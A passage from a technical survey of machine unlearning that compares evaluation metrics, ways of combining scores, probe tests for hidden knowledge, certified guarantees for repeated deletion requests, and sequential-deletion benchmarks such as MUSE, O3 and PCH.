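Extraction strength ranked first in the original test, and in the repeat it did better than any other metric based on the model's output. The membership attacks were good at detecting knowledge in the first test, but compression often reversed their results. MUSE's privacy measure relies on one of these attacks, Min-K% Prob.

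Lee, Kim and Jo changed the formulas because the originals penalise only rises. Compression can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the original Q gives full marks for that. Their versions penalise changes in both directions. For further training, with both scores rising, the formula is

R′ = 1 − |difference between the two rises| / (sum of the two rises).

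In the example above, the new formula gives 1 − 0.3/0.7 = 0.57, higher than the original 0.4. It always gives a higher score when the unlearned model recovers faster than the reference model. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's low score to this fast recovery, so the new formula cannot explain the score's fall from 0.70 to 0.46. The different set of unlearned models is a more likely cause, which means a metric's robustness depends partly on which models the tester has.

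The ranking also changes with the type of model. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a model that reads images as well as text. BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the correct answer, scored highest of their 13 metrics, at 0.95. A version of ROUGE came second, at 0.92, although ROUGE had done poorly on text models. Min-K%++ was again the worst, at 0.49. A metric's score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence for using it on another.

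Recovery tests are also too demanding for everyday use because they require access to the weights and further training, which takes compute. Dorna and colleagues recommend them for a final audit before release. The researchers tried a third kind of test, which reads answers from a middle layer of the model, but dropped it because the resulting models did badly on every metric and nearly all the metrics received perfect scores on the test.

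### How the combination of scores decides the winner

Dorna and colleagues next compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, using three scores from 0 to 1. *Forgetting* combines the four metrics that they considered best at detecting knowledge, reversed so that less knowledge gives a higher score. *Privacy* measures how closely the results of four membership attacks match those for the reference model. *Utility* combines TOFU's Model Utility with a check for gibberish, relative to the original model. The last two columns are harmonic means:

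| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three scores | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
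| Refusal training with preferences | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget. The paper reports 0.58 for the reference model in each of the last two columns, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.

Leaving out the privacy score moves gradient difference from last place to first. The method made the answers much less likely than they would be under a reference model, and only the privacy score penalises that. Without it, six of the eight methods beat the reference model they are supposed to match, because the forgetting score rewards every further drop in the answers' likelihood, even below the reference model's level.

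The choice of mean matters too. Researchers could combine three scores a, b and c with the arithmetic mean, (a + b + c)/3, or the geometric mean, the cube root of a × b × c, instead of the harmonic mean, which TOFU also uses for Model Utility.

RMU has three similar scores, while gradient difference has two high ones and one near zero:

| Mean | RMU (0.47, 0.50, 0.61) | Gradient difference (0.97, 0.003, 0.79) |
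|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Geometric | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Harmonic | 0.52 | 0.01 |

All three means give RMU nearly the same score. The arithmetic mean would rank gradient difference second of the eight methods, ahead of RMU, because its excellent forgetting compensates for its failure on privacy. The geometric and harmonic means both rank gradient difference last. The harmonic mean is the most severe, and suits cases where failure on any one measure makes a method unusable. However, the lowest score almost entirely determines the result, so four methods score 0.14 or 0.15 overall even though their forgetting scores range from 0.08 to 0.63.

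Chen and colleagues scored unlearning methods by the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness to recovery attacks. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.622, higher than three of the ten unlearning methods. Gradient ascent, one of the three, scored 0.574 despite a utility of only 0.066. Its robustness was the highest of all, since a broken model has few answers for an attacker to recover. A harmonic mean would lower its score to about 0.17.

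The forgetting score has a larger problem that a different type of mean would not fix. It averages so many measures that it barely distinguishes the original model, which was trained on the forget set, from the reference model, which was not. The original model scored 0.687 and the reference model 0.696.

Rankings also depend on how researchers choose each method's settings. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings per method and picked the best by forgetting and utility alone, because a real developer would have no reference model for measuring privacy. When Lee, Kim and Jo included privacy in the choice, AltPO's privacy score was 0.95 instead of 0.06, and gradient difference's was 0.79 instead of 0.003. In their ranking, AltPO came first and RMU sixth. Other details of the two comparisons may differ too, but many of the privacy failures in the first table are probably due more to the selection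 rule than to the methods.

A small lead is weak evidence that one method is better. SimNPO originally ranked above RMU, but when Cai and colleagues used the same code base in 2026, RMU scored 0.54 and SimNPO 0.49.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) argues that no single number can capture forgetting, robustness and utility, so it reports separate measures and adds summary scores only for quick comparison. *FIT to Forget* likewise uses two scores, Forget Degree and Retain Utility.

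### Accuracy at the output and inside the model

All the metrics in the first table use a model's answers or the probabilities it gives them. Image classifiers offer a simple way to test a model's internal layers as well. Most of the layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer uses the features to choose a label. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested these two parts separately after models had unlearned whole classes of images.

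They used a *linear probe*. The tester freezes the features, discards the final layer and trains a new one on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. If the new layer recognises the forgotten class, the features still separate it from the others. The table shows accuracy on forgotten classes, in per cent:

| Model | Output, CIFAR-10 (1 class) | Probe, CIFAR-10 (1 class) | Probe, CIFAR-100 (1 class) | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet (20 classes) |
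|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Reference model | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 73.6 | 61.1 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |

UNSIR trains the model on noise designed to damage its performance on the forgotten class, then restores it on the other classes. SalUn trains the model on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

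After unlearning by training with random labels, the model never predicted the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, yet a probe recognised the class almost as well as before. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the final layer, which has one weight vector per class. Each vector normally points in the same direction as the average features of its class. Unlearning turned the forgotten class's vector away from that direction but left the features largely unchanged.

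To confirm this, they let each method change only the final layer. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0.01% or less with every method, while accuracy on the retained data stayed above 93%. The features in these models were identical to those in the original, so near-zero forget accuracy does not show that a model's internal features have changed.

The probe figures are harder to interpret because the reference model also does well. It never saw the forgotten class, but features it learned from other images still separate that class. On CIFAR-100, its probe accuracy was higher than that of the original model and every unlearned model. Only accuracy above the reference model's can count as a remnant of the deleted images. By that standard, random labels left a 15-point remnant on CIFAR-10 and NegGrad+ left none, while all five methods left at least 24 points on Tiny-ImageNet.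 *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) uses this difference from the reference model as its measure.

A reference model is also necessary because probe accuracy depends on how the tester trains the probe. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) used the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and found a probe accuracy of 45.1% for its retrained model. One unlearned model had a probe accuracy of 74.7%, although its output accuracy was zero. The same probe accuracy could therefore look like a strong remnant in one experiment and better than perfect forgetting in another. The paper recommends probing only as a sanity check.

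Gao and colleagues propose fixing each class's final-layer weights to its average features, so that a method cannot succeed by changing only that layer. With UNSIR, this reduced probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2% and left retained accuracy almost unchanged at 91.8%. They count results below the reference model as an improvement, but if the goal is to match a model that never saw the data, 31.2% is far below the target of 77.4%. The remedy also worked unevenly, and with random labels the model still classified examples from the forgotten class correctly 80.7% of the time.

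Lee, Kim and Jo developed an internal measure for language models that does not need a trained probe. The original model reads a TOFU question and its answer, and the tester notes the log-probability of the key words, such as "historical fiction". The tester then replaces the original model's activations at one layer with those of the reference model reading the same text. The log-probability falls by an amount d₁, which shows how much the original model knows at that layer and the reference model lacks. Repeating this with the unlearned model's activations gives a fall d₂. The share erased at that layer is

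d₂/d₁, limited to values between 0 and 1.

If d₁ is 2.0 and d₂ is 0.5, unlearning has erased a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these shares over the layers where d₁ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger d₁.

The metric had the highest overall score of the 20 compared, 0.95, though its developers ran the comparison themselves and used only TOFU. Models that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, as they should. A model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.08. Its score was 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts, so its refusals had hidden knowledge that was almost intact.

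Deep erasure does not guarantee privacy either. The selected UNDIAL model had the highest depth score of the eight methods, 0.87, but scored only 0.09 on the membership attacks.

### Whether hidden knowledge counts as forgotten

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 methods for image classifiers by strengthening features linked to the forgotten class while the model was running. Most models recognised the class again, and the paper concludes that suppressing an answer is not true unlearning. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that the features of many unlearned models stayed closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, and that current methods mostly changed the final layer. The similarity measure behind that finding, CKA, is weak evidence at least for language models, because it had the lowest overall score (0.05)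 in Lee, Kim and Jo's test.

The survey *SoK* (2025) defends suppression as a practical choice. Complete removal may require changing every weight, can damage the model and is hard to guarantee. With suppression, a developer can block harmful or copyrighted output at any stage between the prompt and the reply.

Part of the disagreement is about what "unlearning" means. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), like Thaker and colleagues, argues for restricting the term, and accepts only the reference model as the standard. It classes refusals, edited answers and lowered probabilities as other kinds of intervention. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) adds that exact deletion is distinct from changed behaviour, since a retrained model may still reproduce a deleted fact it learned from other documents.

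The reference-model standard also allows an unlearned model to contain some readable information about the forgotten material, since Gao and colleagues' own reference models do. It is fair to criticize many unlearned models for containing more of this information than a reference model would, and both the CIFAR-10 results for random labels and the depth scores for refusal training support that criticism.

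That excess matters more if people can download the model, because they can then retrain its final layer. Users who can only send prompts cannot run a probe, so tests with many reworded questions are more relevant to the risk they pose.

A probe also needs labelled examples of the forgotten class, which an outsider may not have. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) therefore separately measures what someone can recover with only the released model and synthetic images. This distinction matters even more for private facts, because an attacker who must already know a person's address to train the probe learns nothing from it. The privacy risk is that an attacker who doesn't know the address could extract it from the model's activations after the person asked the developer to delete it.

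## 2021 to 2026: the theory of repeated deletion

A method can pass every test described so far and still fail against a better attack. *Certified unlearning* methods instead come with a mathematical proof that the unlearned model will be close to a reference model. The proofs below mostly concern simple models, but they clarify what a test of repeated deletion has to measure.

### From one deletion to many

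Let Dₜ be the training data left after deletion request t, and let A(Dₜ) be a reference model trained only on Dₜ. The (ε, δ) guarantee applies the two inequalities from the NeurIPS competition to the unlearned model Mₜ and A(Dₜ). Under this guarantee, for any set of possible models, each model's probability of falling in the set is at most e^ε times the other's, plus δ. The competition's organisers could only estimate ε from hundreds of models, whereas a proof gives an upper bound on it.

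ε limits how much more likely any outcome can be under unlearning than under retraining, or the reverse. With ε = 0.5 the factor is e^0.5, or 1.65. Someone who starts out thinking that unlearning and retraining are equally likely can then become at most 62% sure of either by examining the model. With ε = 3 the figure is 95%, which is little protection. δ allows for rare exceptions, and *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes it as a small probability of violating the stricter limit.

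*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) stresses that "certified" refers to this closeness and not to passing any particular audit, though an audit can still expose a weak guarantee. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) presents a test that gives a lower bound on ε at a chosen confidence level. A high bound is direct evidence of weak unlearning, but a low bound proves little.

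Certified methods usually add random noise to the weights. If the unlearned weights are within a distance Δ of the retrained ones, enough noise hides the difference. The noise needed grows in proportion to Δ, and too much noise ruins the model.

A proof that bounds Δ for one deletion relies on the assumption that the method starts from a properly trained model. From the second request on, the method starts from its own approximate output, so the assumption no longer holds and the error may grow with every request. A sequence of deletions also gives outsiders several models to compare, and people can choose their requests after seeing earlier models.

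### Keeping the error bounded

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020; conference version 2021) introduced the first methods whose error and running time per request do not grow with the number of requests. In earlier certified methods, one or the other grew in proportion to that number.

Their main result applies to *strongly convex* models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss of such a model is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that retraining always reaches. After each deletion, the method starts from the previous weights, takes a few steps of gradient descent (ordinary training) on the remaining data, and adds noise to the copy it publishes.

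The proof rests on two facts. Deleting one record moves the lowest point by at most a small distance s, and the training steps multiply the model's distance from the lowest point by a factor q below 1. If eₜ is the distance after request t, then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ q · (eₜ + s).

With q = 0.5 and a model that starts at the lowest point, the limit is 0.5s after one request, 0.75s after two and 0.875s after three, and it never exceeds s. For other values of q, it never exceeds s · q/(1 − q). If the developer left the weights unchanged, the limit would be 300s after 300 requests. Because the error stays bounded, the same amount of noise is enough at every stage.

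The developer can keep a private, noise-free copy of the weights and start the next update from it. This saves computation, but the private copy does not meet the guarantee, so people have to trust the developer to protect it. The developer can instead keep only the noisy published model, which Neel and colleagues call *perfect* unlearning. Each update then needs more steps to recover from the noise, and the number of steps rises slowly as requests accumulate.

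The noise also limits the attack that compares models from before and after a deletion, which exposed deleted images even when the developer had retrained from scratch. A (2ε, 2δ) guarantee holds even if an outsider sees both models. A certified method can therefore protect people better against this attack than exact retraining does.

### Requests chosen after seeing the model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. If a security researcher publishes an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people are likely to ask first. Such requests are *adaptive*, which means they depend on models the developer has already released.

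Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, proved that adaptive requests break the guarantee of SISA, the method that trains separate models on random shards of the data. With 300 items as an example, their argument runs as follows:

1. The training data contains two copies of each item. The developer assigns the 600 records at random to three shards. Each shard's model is a simple lookup table that gives the label of any item it has seen and answers "unknown" to the rest, and the majority answer wins.
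2. The two copies of an item land in different shards with probability 2/3. Two of the three models then know the label, and the system is right. If both copies land in the same shard, two models answer "unknown" and the system is wrong. It is therefore right about roughly 200 items.
3. The requester asks the developer to delete every item that the system labels correctly.
4. About 100 items remain, each with both copies in one shard. SISA does not reshuffle the remaining records, so it gets all 100 wrong.
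5. Retraining from scratch would assign the records to shards again and get about 67 items right. The chance of getting all 100 wrong is (1/3)^100, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

SISA is thus certain to produce a result that retraining would almost never produce, and no useful value of ε can bound the difference. This happens because SISA makes its random split only once, and the requests depended on that split. If the requester had chosen the 200 items in advance, the split of the remaining records would still have been random and SISA would have been exact.

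Lookup tables are artificial, so Gupta and colleagues also attacked neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, with all the shard models public. They guessed that each training image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about its label. With six shards, the guesses were right 30% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. They then deleted the images that seemed to belong to the first three shards. If unlearning were equivalent to full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the other three in half of all trials. Over 300 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the actual rate was 89% to 95%.

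Adding noise during training stopped the attack. At the strongest setting the interval was 49% to 60%, which is consistent with retraining, but accuracy after deletion fell from 50.7% to 45.5%. The noise was also too weak for the guarantee that Gupta and colleagues had proved, so the result shows only that this attack failed.

Their theorem extends any guarantee for fixed requests to adaptive ones, if the published outputs reveal very little about the method's random choices. A developer could add noise to the shards' vote, count the answers given, and retrain everything once the answers might have revealed too much. The theorem covers any type of model, including neural networks, but Gupta and colleagues concede that its bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings.

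A method needs no such repair if it uses no randomness, like Cao and Yang's stored sums, or if it draws its random numbers only after each request arrives, like the basic method of Neel and colleagues.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even the adaptive guarantee does not ensure deletion, because later requests can carry information about a deleted record. Suppose Ben asks for deletion only if Ann's record was in the training data. After the developer deletes both records, even a perfectly retrained model may show that Ben's is missing. Anyone who knows how Ben decides can then infer that Ann's record was in the original training data.

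### Which model a later release should match

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, questioned the usual choice of reference. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara ask for deletion in that order. There are two possible references for the model released after Cara's request:

- The *cumulative* reference is a new model trained without Ann, Ben or Cara. Most earlier work on certified sequences uses it.
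- The *counterfactual* reference is a model trained without Cara, from which the developer then unlearns Ann and Ben just as in the real sequence. An empty third request stands in for Cara's.

The cumulative reference differs from the original training set by more people with each deletion request. If the developer keeps no hidden copy, later requests then need more noise or more computation, even when they come from unconnected people. The counterfactual reference removes this disadvantage. Cara presumably wants to know whether the model would look different if the developer had never had the data, and the counterfactual reference corresponds to that question.

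Ann's guarantee remains valid after the later requests. But the three guarantees do not together guarantee that the model resembles one trained without all three people. The counterfactual reference model has also gone through the earlier unlearning, so if that unlearning reduced accuracy, it did so in both models, and comparing them does not reveal the loss. Benarroch and colleagues therefore prove separately that the loss of accuracy levels off as requests accumulate.

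Their method, CoSU, takes a fixed number of noisy training steps after each request, and the amount of noise depends on how many records the request covers. They tested it on the digits in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits labelled by writer. The training set had 279,306 images from 2,480 writers, and each of 100 requests deleted all the images by one randomly chosen writer. The model was a logistic regression on features from a fixed image network. The guarantee was ε = 0.5, with δ equal to one divided by the number of images.

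| Method | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy | Training steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 88.3% (after the last request) | – | 200 |
| CoSU, 5 steps | 81.0% | 77.4% | 5 |
| CoSU, 15 steps | 83.6% | 80.3% | 15 |
| CoSU, 31 steps | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31 |
| CoSU, 51 steps | 87.4% | 86.6% | 51 |
| Noise in the original training, all images | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0 |
| Noise in the original training, at most 34 images per writer | 79.6% | 79.6% | 0 |

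The methods in the last two rows use *differential privacy*, which adds enough noise during the original training to hide any one writer's contribution and leaves the model unchanged when a deletion request arrives. CoSU with 51 steps came within a point of full retraining with about a quarter of the compute.

In another test, of 50 requests to delete one image each, CoSU needed 5 steps per request to reach similar accuracy to Descent-to-Delete, which needed about 340. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Descent-to-Delete has to match the cumulative reference.

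The counterfactual guarantee assumes that the requests are independent. To see what happens when they are not, Benarroch and colleagues split one writer's images across several requests and certified each request separately. They ran the process 1,024 times with the writer in the training data and 1,024 times without, then measured how well an attacker could distinguish the two cases. A level of μ means the cases are as hard to tell apart as two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The guarantee for each request limited μ to 0.30.

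| Requests per writer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured level | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

With eight requests, the attacker's result was three times the limit, although each request had met its own guarantee. The target, 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image, was a deliberate worst case. For an ordinary writer, the level never exceeded 0.14. Benarroch and colleagues conclude that a developer must merge related requests or certify them jointly. That may be difficult, since a developer may not know that two people coordinated their requests.

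The method also requires the developer to withdraw each old model when releasing a new one, and deletion requests must not depend on released models.

### How the choice of requests affects accuracy

Related requests can also harm accuracy. Cianfarani and Cohen studied how much people could reduce a model's accuracy by choosing what to delete, even if the developer retrains perfectly every time. They distinguish adaptive requests from *collective* ones, which draw on knowledge of the whole training set. For example, members of an authors' guild can vote to withdraw all their books together, while participants in an anonymous medical study can only act individually.

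Coordinating deletion requests can increase the damage they do. Suppose a model memorises the labels of two equally common groups and loses its knowledge of a group only when every record in that group is gone. The number of training records in each group is random, and the requesters can delete half the expected total. Each group then has about a 50% chance of being small enough to delete completely. People acting individually pick a group blindly and succeed half the time. A collective that knows the sizes picks the smaller group and succeeds three-quarters of the time, failing only when both groups are too large. It therefore does 1.5 times as much damage on average. For individuals, the largest advantage from adaptivity that Cianfarani and Cohen found in this kind of model was only a factor of about 1.06.

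They then deleted 9,000 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. The original model's accuracy was about 88%.

| Order of deletion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable images first, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| Most valuable images first, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

An image's value estimates how much it contributes to accuracy. When the developer retrains, a fully informed collective in theory gains nothing from adapting, because the final model depends only on which images were deleted. The large gain from re-ranking shows that the initial ranking was far from the best plan.

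The result also depended on the unlearning method. With SCRUB, deleting the most valuable images in the fixed order did not appear to reduce accuracy. The retrained model, which serves as the reference, did lose accuracy, so SCRUB's apparent stability was a departure from the reference rather than an advantage. Most evaluations delete random images, so they would have shown a smaller difference. The experiment covers only one network and one dataset, and it relies on a rough approximation of each image's value.

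### How many steps a long sequence needs

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies convex models with roughly as many weights as training records. The developer deletes records one at a time, up to a fixed share of the dataset. Neel and colleagues' general bounds do not guarantee good accuracy in this setting.

Shang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Newton steps. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, while a Newton step also uses its curvature to jump close to the lowest point. They found how many Newton steps per deletion are enough to keep both the guarantee and the model's accuracy:

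| | Guarantee for each release separately | Guarantee for the whole series of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps a private copy without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Developer keeps only the noisy published model | 2 | 3 |

The second column matters if outsiders can save every release and compare them. For the same error in the weights, protecting a series of T releases takes √T times as much noise as protecting one, or about 17 times as much for 300 releases. The extra Newton step reduces the error enough to keep the noise tolerable. Shang and colleagues also proved that fewer steps are not enough in the worst case at the precision they required.

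A simulation with 1,200 records and 300 deletions measured how far the weights were from those of a retrained model, as a multiple of the permitted error. At the last deletion, with protection for the whole series and no private copy, the starting point was 3,347 times the permitted error away, mostly because of the noise in the previous release. The first Newton step reduced this to 139, and the final distance was 0.028. The final figure is small partly because the method checks its precision after each step and continues if necessary. In a separate comparison, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed further work after the third step. Gradient descent used at least 125 times as much computation overall.

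The theory requires a large dataset, a convex loss and normally distributed inputs. It also requires the order of deletions to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover adaptive requests.

### What a sequential test has to compare

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) studies models that also learn new tasks between deletions. It requires its guarantee to hold at every point in time and for every permitted history of requests. A test that follows this standard needs a new reference model at each stage. If the same reference were used throughout, with only the first deleted group left out of its training data, it would still have been trained on the groups deleted later, and a method that had properly forgotten those groups would appear to have failed.

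With adaptive requests, two methods that face the same requester may delete different records. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes a test in which, at each stage after the first, a rule chooses one of two candidate records to delete based on the method's latest release. The study compares every release with exact retraining on that method's own remaining data and records the largest error in the sequence.

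With a fixed order of 300 requests, six methods can share 300 cumulative references, but with adaptive requests they may need 1,800. Counterfactual references are also specific to each method, and the one for request 300 requires a full training run followed by 300 unlearning updates. A practical test might therefore compare models with these references at only some stages.

The split-writer experiment shows that independent and related requests need separate tests. A benchmark that deletes unrelated people one by one does not test the deletion of a family or a company's staff over several requests. Benchmark designers should state whether the requesters see earlier models.

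None of these guarantees covers large language models in practice. Those of Neel, Benarroch and Shang and their colleagues all rely on convexity, but a language model's loss has many local minima. Two retraining runs can end at very different weights, so there is no single retrained model to measure distance from. The theorem of Gupta and colleagues applies to nonconvex models, but it requires an unlearning method that already has a guarantee for deletion requests fixed in advance. SISA has one, but it requires too much computation at that scale, and the theorem's bounds would still be too loose.

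## 2024 to 2026: streams of deletion requests for text models

Because no proof covers large language models in practice, developers have to test how a series of deletion requests affects a model. The first experiments, in 2024, used three or four requests. By 2026, the longest used 300.

### MUSE: one large request or several smaller ones

Besides its four measures for a single request, MUSE has two criteria that concern the developer's workload. *Scalability* is how well a method works as one forget set grows, and *sustainability* is how well it works over several requests in a row.

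Lee and colleagues enlarged their forget set of news articles from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. To test scalability, they unlearned forget sets of four sizes, each in a single request. To test sustainability, they divided the 3.3 million tokens into four parts, F₁ to F₄, and unlearned one part after another. Both tests end with the same articles removed, but by different routes:

- one large request: U(M₀, F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ ∪ F₄)
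- four requests: U(U(U(U(M₀, F₁), F₂), F₃), F₄)

With one large request, the method starts from an undamaged model and works on all the articles together. In the series, the fourth round starts from a model that three earlier rounds have changed, and the method no longer trains on the articles in F₁, so nothing in its objective keeps them forgotten. A method could therefore pass either test and fail the other.

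Lee and colleagues ran both tests on gradient ascent, NPO and the versions of each that also use the retain set. Their published curves plot only retained knowledge, which was lowest with the largest forget set and, in the series, tended to drop sharply as requests accumulated. The curves don't show whether the models later regained knowledge of the first articles they had unlearned.

Privacy law limits how long a developer can wait to combine deletion requests into one large request. In Lee and colleagues' example, Alice asks for deletion and Bob asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to fulfill each request, so it must unlearn Alice's data first and then apply Bob's request to the updated model.

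### O3: three or four requests without a retain set

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, designed a method specifically for series of requests. Their method, O3, leaves the original weights unchanged and has two added parts. The first is an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, which they train to give refusals or random answers to forget-set questions. The second is a detector that estimates how closely a user's input x resembles material from any earlier request, as a number w(x) between 0 and 1. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, h its input, and A and B the adapter's two small matrices, the layer computes

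Wh + w(x) · ABh.

The value of w(x) is close to 0 for unrelated questions, so the model behaves as before, and close to 1 for questions about forgotten material, so the adapter takes full effect. All requests share one adapter, so training on a new request could undo an earlier one. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues add a penalty that pushes each update of A towards directions at right angles to those from the previous request.

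They tested O3 on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters in three settings:

- four requests to forget school science questions, on biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn
- three requests to forget TOFU authors, using the benchmark's sets of 2, 10 and 20 people
- three requests to forget categories of customer queries, about work, travel and the home

The other methods could use a retain set, while O3 used none. The table shows results for TOFU. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on the forget-set questions used for unlearning and the second is accuracy on retained authors, both in per cent:

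| Method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0 / 85.8 | 87.3 / 85.8 | 85.3 / 85.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.0 / 81.0 | 17.6 / 19.0 | 17.1 / 19.0 |
| Gradient difference | 78.1 / 81.9 | 62.5 / 70.4 | 16.5 / 19.0 |
| SOPO | 25.6 / 83.7 | 34.1 / 81.5 | 34.5 / 80.2 |
| O3 | 12.5 / 85.1 | 15.8 / 85.0 | 15.5 / 84.9 |

SOPO is refusal training with an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss. After one request, the models trained with gradient ascent and gradient difference had forgotten too little and were only slightly damaged. After the third, both had collapsed and answered no questions about real authors or world facts correctly. A test with a single request would have missed this collapse. The requests also grew larger, so their number was not the only cause.

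O3 did worse on customer queries, where the model still classified 50.5% of the forget set correctly after the second request and 40.6% after the third.

Gao and colleagues also rank the methods by the total drop in two forget scores divided by the total drop in three utility scores. This ratio is unstable when a method barely lowers utility. From their TOFU figures, O3's ratio after the third request is 140.1/1.3, or about 108, and SOPO's is 100.8/10.0, or about 10. O3's forget scores fell about 40% more than SOPO's, but its ratio is more than ten times as high. If O3's retained accuracy had been half a point lower, its ratio would have been about 78.

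They avoided a retain set and left the weights unchanged for two reasons. Methods that need retained examples did much worse when only about 250, or 5% of the full set, were available. Performance outside the subject of the requests also worsened as requests accumulated. By the fourth science request, refusal training and SOPO had reduced accuracy by about 20% on a test of common sense and 30% on another general test.

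Xu and colleagues object that the original weights under an O3 adapter still contain the forgotten material, which someone could reactivate. Gao and colleagues reply that outsiders cannot tell which model a company is running anyway, and that cryptographic checks could verify O3 as easily as a retrained model. That reply applies to a company that keeps its weights private, but anyone who downloads a model with an O3 adapter can remove the adapter. This is one reason to question whether such methods should be ranked alongside those that change the weights.

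### PCH: up to 300 requests

In 2026, Xu and colleagues released PCH, a benchmark for long series, together with an unlearning method of their own called FIT. The letters stand for personal information, copyright and harmful content. GPT-4o wrote 200 items of each kind:

- invented people with a name, age, address, occupation and description
- imitation research papers and pieces of code, standing in for copyrighted work
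- rumours, biased statements, conspiracy theories and similar text, without dangerous instructions

Each item has one question whose answer is a phrase copied from the item. For example, the answer to the question about which street Liam Hawthorne lives on is "7928 Everglow St." The original model learned all 600 items, and the reference model learned only the 300 in the final retain set. Xu and colleagues then removed the other 300 from the original model, one request at a time, and tested it after every 60 requests.

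The forget set at each test contains everything deleted so far. The retain set contains everything else, including items whose requests have not arrived yet, so it shrinks from 540 items at the first test to 300 at the last. The results are averages over five runs.

PCH covers a broader mix of content than TOFU, but all three kinds are short synthetic texts added by fine-tuning. It therefore shares TOFU's limits as a stand-in for knowledge a model learns in its main training. Xu and colleagues also fix the order of requests in advance, and they acknowledge that real requests may depend on one another in more complex ways.

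### Forget Degree and Retain Utility

PCH uses three measures on both sets: the correct answer's average probability per token, ROUGE-L, and accuracy, which is the same token-by-token measure as exact memorisation. For the forget set, their geometric mean is

F = (probability × ROUGE-L × accuracy)^(1/3).

Let F_ref be the reference model's value on the same set. The ratio F/F_ref is 1 when the two models match, so the distance from 1 measures how far unlearning has missed its target. Subtracting this distance from 1 gives a score where higher is better, and a floor at zero prevents negative values:

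Forget Degree = max(0, 1 − |F/F_ref − 1|).

Retain Utility uses the same formula with the retain-set values R and R_ref. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a model loses as many points for being 10% below the reference as for being 10% above it.

Suppose the reference model's three forget-set scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their product is 0.064, so F_ref = 0.4. Suppose also that R_ref = 0.9. Four invented models would then score as follows:

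| Model | F | Forget Degree | R | Retain Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched original | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Collapsed | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Forgets slightly too little | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Forgets slightly too much | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

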